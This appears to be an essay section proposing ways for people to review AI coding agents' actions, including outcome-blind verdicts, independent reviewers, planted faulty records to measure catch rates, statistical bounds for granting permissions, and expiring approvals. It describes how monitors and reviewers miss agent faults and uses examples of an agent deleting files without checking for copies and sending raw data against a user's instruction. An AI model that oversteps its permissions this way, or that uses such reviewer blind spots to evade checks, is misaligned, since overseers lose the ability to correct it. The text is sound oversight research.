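Suppose the checkout agent had found a complete copy, deleted the directory and left the developer to review the deletion afterwards. On an ordinary review screen, the developer would still see the passing tests first and have one button to press. Someone reading the log a month later could take that click as a reason to let the agent delete more. Seven changes to how people review agents could make this less likely. They address different causes, and researchers have tested only some of them on people who supervise AI agents.

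### Judging the action before seeing the result

In outcome-blind review, the reviewer sees the situation and the action but not the result, which removes the source of outcome bias. For the checkout agent, software would end the log right after the delete command. The reviewer would see the developer's request, whatever the agent had read by then, and the command, but not the tests, which ran later. The developer would still review the finished work as usual. Blind review only needs to cover a random sample, because its purpose is to find out how the agent behaves.

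Some scientific journals already make decisions this way for studies called registered reports. The journal reviews the question and method and agrees to publish before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 randomly chosen ordinary studies. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary studies but only 44% of the registered reports.

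Part of that gap probably exists because journals can no longer turn down disappointing results. But the format also makes it harder for researchers to adjust an analysis until it gives the answer they wanted, and researchers may choose the format for hypotheses they doubt. So we can't tell from the comparison how much one reviewer's verdict on one study would change.

A randomised trial described in Science News' *Journal bias* comes closer. More than 200 peer reviewers each rated an invented medical paper that reported either a positive result or no clear difference. The two versions had identical methods sections, but reviewers rated the methods higher in the positive one. The researchers had also hidden five errors in each version. Reviewers found an average of 0.85 when the paper reported no difference and 0.41 when it reported a positive result. A good result seems to make people check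 less carefully as well as judge more kindly. Every reviewer saw some result, though, so the trial can't show what they would have found with the results removed.

Hiding the result also loses useful information. A broken page, for example, may reveal a dependency that nobody had documented. It is therefore better to delay the result than to withhold it. The reviewer records a verdict on the action, and the software locks that verdict before showing what happened. The result can then inform the decision about whether to keep the work and the team's view of how risky such deletions are. To change the verdict on the agent's conduct, the reviewer would have to name a fact the agent could have found at the time.

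An organisation could also let a random half of its reviewers see the result from the start. Comparing the two halves would show how much good results raise approval and how much bad ones lower it, which the surgery experiments could not.

Hiding the result from reviewers is hard. Logs often mix an action with its consequences, and the agent writes its summary after the work ends. Software can remove the summary and everything logged after the action, but reviewers may still assume that a task in the queue went well. The sample should therefore include failed tasks and actions that people refused. As a check, reviewers could also record a guess at the result with each verdict. If their guesses are much more accurate than always guessing "success", something in the record is probably revealing the result.

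The closest test on agents' work used AI models as judges. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, simulated a customer-support desk and planted single faults in correct runs. In one, the agent paid the right refund but never checked that the customer was eligible. When a fault left the final reply unchanged, a model given only the request and the reply couldn't tell the faulty run from the original. Given all the steps and told to check them, the same model caught every such fault and flagged none of 100 faultless runs.

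The judge model's instructions mattered as well as the evidence it saw. When it saw every step but had to judge only the reply, it flagged faulty runs 69 percentage points more often than the originals. Telling it to check each step raised the difference to 100 points. But the step-checking judge caught only 9 of 50 false promises that Mohammadi had added to replies, so reviewing an agent's steps can't replace checking its output.

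### Reviewers with no stake in the work

The developer who chose the agent and wrote the request has more reason to excuse what it did than a colleague from another team whose targets don't depend on the agent's output and who won't be blamed for its mistakes. Passi and Singh recommend independent review with access to incident records, and say overseers need time, training and authority to act on what they find. No study appears to have compared involved and independent reviewers of the same agent's work.

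An outsider may not know that the neighbouring directory held only generated files, but that is less of a handicap than it seems, because the agent didn't know either unless it checked.

Independent reviewers can still miss many errors. *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of academic publishing, describes an experiment with more than 600 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. Researchers gave them papers with nine major errors added, and the reviewers found between 2.6 and 3 on average, or about 30%. If two such reviewers missed errors independently, they would both miss 49% (0.7 × 0.7) and together catch 51%. In practice, a second reviewer would probably add less than this, because an error that one expert overlooks is often hard for others to see.

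A second AI model costs less than a second person, but its reliability depends on how much it checks. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gave an AI reviewer drafts that contained either no error or one wrong financial figure. The reviewer caught a third of the errors when it could look up only one line of the company's accounts, and all of them when it could look up nine.

The second reviewer, human or AI, shouldn't see anyone else's opinion before reaching a verdict. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested AI judges that could run code and inspect the files an agent had worked on. After a casual remark that the agent might not have finished, a judge reversed about one in ten of its correct verdicts. The judges collected the right evidence but reinterpreted it to fit the hint, and more investigation often made this worse. An AI reviewer may also miss the same errors as the agent, especially if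 both run on the same model.

### Planting unsound actions in the queue

Better reviewers and hidden results may raise the catch rate, but an organisation won't know by how much unless it measures that rate. Airports measure theirs with threat image projection. While a screener examines an X-ray of a passenger's bag, the machine sometimes adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb. It records whether the screener spots the item and gives feedback straight away.

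*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed almost 1.2 million of these images, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The machines added an item to about 2.9% of bags. Screeners who caught more of the projected items also caught more of the real ones that testers tried to smuggle through. But screeners did better on the projected items overall, so a screener who catches 90% of them shouldn't expect to catch 90% of real weapons. An organisation that plants cases for its own reviewers should likewise assume their real catch rate is lower than the measured one.

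An engineer could plant a case for the checkout agent by taking the record of a sound deletion and removing the step in which the agent looked for a copy. The tests would still pass and the summary would still read well, so a reviewer who judged by results would approve the deletion. The software would then reveal that the case was planted and withdraw it before anyone acted on it.

The unedited record should go to a different reviewer, to show how often reviewers flag sound actions. In Mohammadi's experiment, the judge that saw only the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of faults, depending on which of four kinds they were, but it flagged the faultless originals just as often, so those rates are not evidence that it could detect the faults.

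Buser and colleagues found that about 100 projected items per screener were enough for a rough but usable comparison between screeners, as long as the items were hard enough. If planted cases make up 3% of a queue, each reviewer would have to judge more than 3,300 cases to see 100 of them. Most teams will do better to measure the whole group's catch rate.

Asking reviewers how well they did is no substitute for measuring it. In Yan's study, participants who set rules in advance felt about as much in control as the others but let more overreaching actions through. In the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants were about equally confident whether they had fixed a silent defect or missed it. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more informative, averaging 4.1 out of 5 when they fixed the defect and 3.5 when they missed it.

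Planted cases may also improve reviewing, because people tend to miss things that seldom occur and planting makes unsound actions less rare. But feedback could mislead reviewers. Baggage screeners who learn that a bag contains no projected item may wrongly conclude that it contains no threat at all, so the software shouldn't tell reviewers which cases are real.

Researchers have planted faults to test people who supervise agents, but only in experiments. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose that AI companies do this routinely, for example by inserting a code change with a hidden back door and recording whether it gets past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. They work at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation that has already planted faults in real agent records to test Anthropic's and OpenAI's automatic reviewers. They knew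 of no published test of the human reviewers who check after those systems. They warn that people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test.

### How many clean reviews justify wider permission

A measured catch rate makes it possible to work out what a clean record is worth. Suppose reviewers examine *n* randomly chosen actions. As before, a share *u* of actions are unsound and reviewers catch a share *c* of those. If they raise no false alarms, the chance that they flag nothing is

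(1 − *cu*)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound on *u* is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives, for large *n*,

*u* ≈ 3 / (*cn*)

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If reviewers catch everything, the formula reduces to 3/*n*, a common rule of thumb in statistics. The catch rate makes a large difference:

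| Catch rate | Upper bound after 300 clean reviews | Clean reviews needed for a bound of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 300 |
| 60% | 1.7% | 500 |
| 20% | 5% | 1,500 |

A manager who sees 300 clean reviews and assumes the reviewers missed nothing would put the upper limit on the true rate of problems at 1%. If reviewers catch only 20% of problems, the limit is 5%. The true rate may be much lower than either figure, but these reviews aren't enough evidence to conclude that.

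The catch rate is uncertain. If reviewers catch 10 of 50 planted cases, the measured rate is 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be 10%, which would raise the bound to 10%. Finding unsound actions among the real cases also raises the bound. The 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7 if reviewers find one and 6.3 if they find two.

Before it starts reviewing, the team also has to decide how many actions to review. Suppose 5% of an agent's deletions are unsound and reviewers catch a fifth of them. There is only about a 5% chance that they will flag nothing in a batch of 300. But if the team keeps reviewing new batches until one has no flagged deletions, it has about a 40% chance of getting one within ten batches. The team also shouldn't count reviews of an older model or a different kind of work.

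The bound also doesn't account for how much damage an unsound action does. A 5% limit might be acceptable for deleting files that have copies but would be far too high for payments to suppliers.

Few organisations have time for 1,500 reviews. Pistillo and colleagues report that AI monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, and that people read about 50 of them. At that pace, people would need almost two years to review 5,000 urgent flags.

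Scarce time is a reason to review fewer actions more carefully. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Suppose a quick review takes 5.8 minutes and catches 20% of unsound actions, while a careful one takes 10.8 minutes and catches 60%. Establishing an upper bound of 1% on the rate of unsound actions would take 1,500 quick reviews, or 145 hours, but only 500 careful ones, or 90 hours.

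The catch rates in that comparison are invented, but whatever the real rates are, total time depends on the minutes per review divided by the catch rate. A slower review therefore saves time if it raises the catch rate by a larger factor than it raises the minutes. Smaller samples also tire reviewers less, which would raise the catch rate if fatigue lowers it, as Turan's model assumes.

### Three answers and an expiry date

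A review form could replace the single "accept" button with three questions:

- Should we keep the result?
- Was the action sound, given what the agent could have known?
- May the agent do this again without asking?

The checkout developer might answer yes, no and no. Anyone who later considered giving the agent more freedom would see that the developer had kept the directory without endorsing the deletion.

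The form should also list the commands and files that the approval covers. As with ratification, the approval shouldn't count if the reviewer lacked a material fact. For example, if the agent's summary didn't mention that three of the deleted files had no copy, someone would have to review the deletion again. Programs such as Hedwig, which use people's decisions to learn when to ask, could learn only from the third answer.

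A refusal can be ambiguous too. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach. A developer who refuses a delete command may want the agent to use a safer command or to leave the directory alone.

Nobody appears to have tested such a form on people reviewing agents, though Mohammadi's AI judge caught more when asked about the steps. The extra questions would take only a few seconds, but that also makes it easy for a hurried reviewer to click yes three times without checking. Planted cases would show how often that happens.

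Helping reviewers stay aware of automation bias, as the EU's AI Act requires, is a weaker remedy. Laux and Ruschemeier object that a system's design and the conditions in which people use it also cause the bias.

Even a yes to the third question shouldn't grant standing permission by itself. Someone else should decide whether to grant it, using the bound from a whole set of reviews. The permission should expire unless someone renews it, which would make it easier to lose than to keep.

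Letting auto-approve permission expire works only if people think before they renew it. In the earlier example, 4% of people on manual approval switch to auto-approve each month and nobody switches back. If permission lasts three months and nobody renews it, about a third of permissions end each month, and the share of people on auto-approve settles at 4 / (4 + 33), or about 11%, instead of reaching 100%. But if people renew 90% of expiring permissions without thinking, only about 3.3% end each month, and the share settles at about 55%.

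Standing permission should name exact folders and commands, because software can misjudge broader categories. Yan built a program that sorts agents' tools by consequences, such as deleting something or spending money, so that one rule can cover many tools. In a simulation, a rule banning one kind of action failed to stop 14% of the tools in that category.

### Prompts that show consequences

Reviewers approve some unsound actions because they can't tell what the actions will do. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, so the request itself doesn't show that sending the file breaks the user's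 instruction.

The paper reports an experiment in which 80 volunteers each judged 12 such requests, half of them unsafe. Each person saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt contained | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
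| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

People approved far fewer unsafe requests when they had more information. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The further gain from stating the consequence may be due to chance, because with only 20 people per prompt, its plausible effect ranged from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. Participants took about twice as long to answer the fuller prompts as the short description and found them more demanding. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people did equally badly with the log and the consequence statement, approving 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each.

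Salerno and colleagues recommend showing that an action is hard to undo, but *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* didn't test whether this helps. In the checkout case, the prompt might read: "Delete 41 files. Three have no copy. Your request was to fix the checkout page." The same statement would be useful at the top of a later review. A "don't ask again" button could come with a list of last month's commands that the new rule would have allowed.

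### Looking for patterns across actions

Some problems show up only when someone compares many actions. Suppose an agent deletes 200 directories in a month and doesn't check for a copy in 20 cases, all of which end well. If ten developers each see two of those cases, none of them has much reason to worry. A monthly count of how often the agent checked first would reveal the habit, however the deletions turned out. Seattle's police supervisors rarely looked for such patterns.

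Software can do most of the counting, since agents' logs record each command. The closest test of this idea, in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, linked steps within a single task. Its monitor traces which files an agent used to create other files, and it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When the monitor could block actions, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, with a small loss of legitimate work.

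People have to know which habits to count, though. Before the biology lab read its agent's record, nobody would have thought to count how many fruit flies the analysis used. So people still need to review a few randomly chosen tasks carefully, partly to discover which habits the software should track.

### A procedure for one deployment

Suppose the online shop has grown into a company with 200 developers. Their coding agent asks before it deletes a directory, and over two months it makes 10,000 such requests. The company wants to know whether it can stop asking. It might proceed as follows:

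1. **Define the permission.** The head of engineering limits it to directories inside the project for which the version history holds a copy of every file. The agent still asks before other deletions, with a prompt that lists the files without copies.
2. **Set the standard.** Because developers can restore these directories, the company decides to accept an unsound rate of up to 2%. It draws 300 eligible requests at random, including some that developers refused, since those deletions would also go ahead if the agent stopped asking.
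3. **Prepare the queue.** Software cuts each record off at the delete command. An engineer adds 40 records with planted faults and the 40 sound records from which they came.
4. **Review.** Two engineers from another team judge whether each deletion was sound. They then see the result, if there was one, and answer the other two questions. Neither sees both records of a pair. A third engineer, who doesn't know which records have planted faults, re-examines every flag.
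5. **Decide.** The head of engineering uses the results to grant or refuse permission for 90 days.
6. **Keep checking.** Reviewers examine ten random deletions a week, and software counts how often the agent looked for a copy first. The permission ends early if the company changes the model or reviewers confirm an unsound deletion.

Suppose the engineers catch 28 of the 40 planted faults and find no unsound deletions among the 300 real requests. Their measured catch rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be as low as 53%. The lower figure gives a bound of 3 / (0.53 × 300), or 1.9%, so the company can grant the permission. Its confidence is slightly below 95% because it also had to estimate the catch rate.

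If the engineers had confirmed one unsound deletion, the bound would be about 3%, and the head of engineering should refuse the permission. Without the planted cases, the company might have assumed that the engineers caught every unsound deletion, calculated a bound of 1.6%, and granted it anyway.

At ten minutes each, the 380 reviews take about 63 hours, or four hours a week for each of the two main reviewers over two months. Answering 10,000 requests at half a minute each takes about 83 hours, so the company could recover the time spent on reviews fairly quickly. A team that gets only 300 requests in two months spends two and a half hours answering them and would do better to keep answering them.

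Nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure. The evidence for its parts varies:

| Part | Tests involving AI agents | Borrowed from |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that show consequences | Tested on 80 people, but the advantage over a full log is uncertain | Research on security warnings |
| Verdict before the result | None on people reviewing agents | Registered reports |
| Reviewers with no stake | None comparing them with involved reviewers | Peer review and police oversight |
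| Planted faults | Used in experiments on people and automatic reviewers, with no published routine use on human reviewers | Airport screening |
| Comparison with the original sound records | Tested on AI judges | Software testing |
| Three separate answers | None on people, but the question changed what an AI judge caught | The law of ratification |
| Separate decision and expiry date | None | Government purchasing rules, for the separate decision |
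| Counts across many actions | Only a monitor that links steps within one task | Police early-warning systems |
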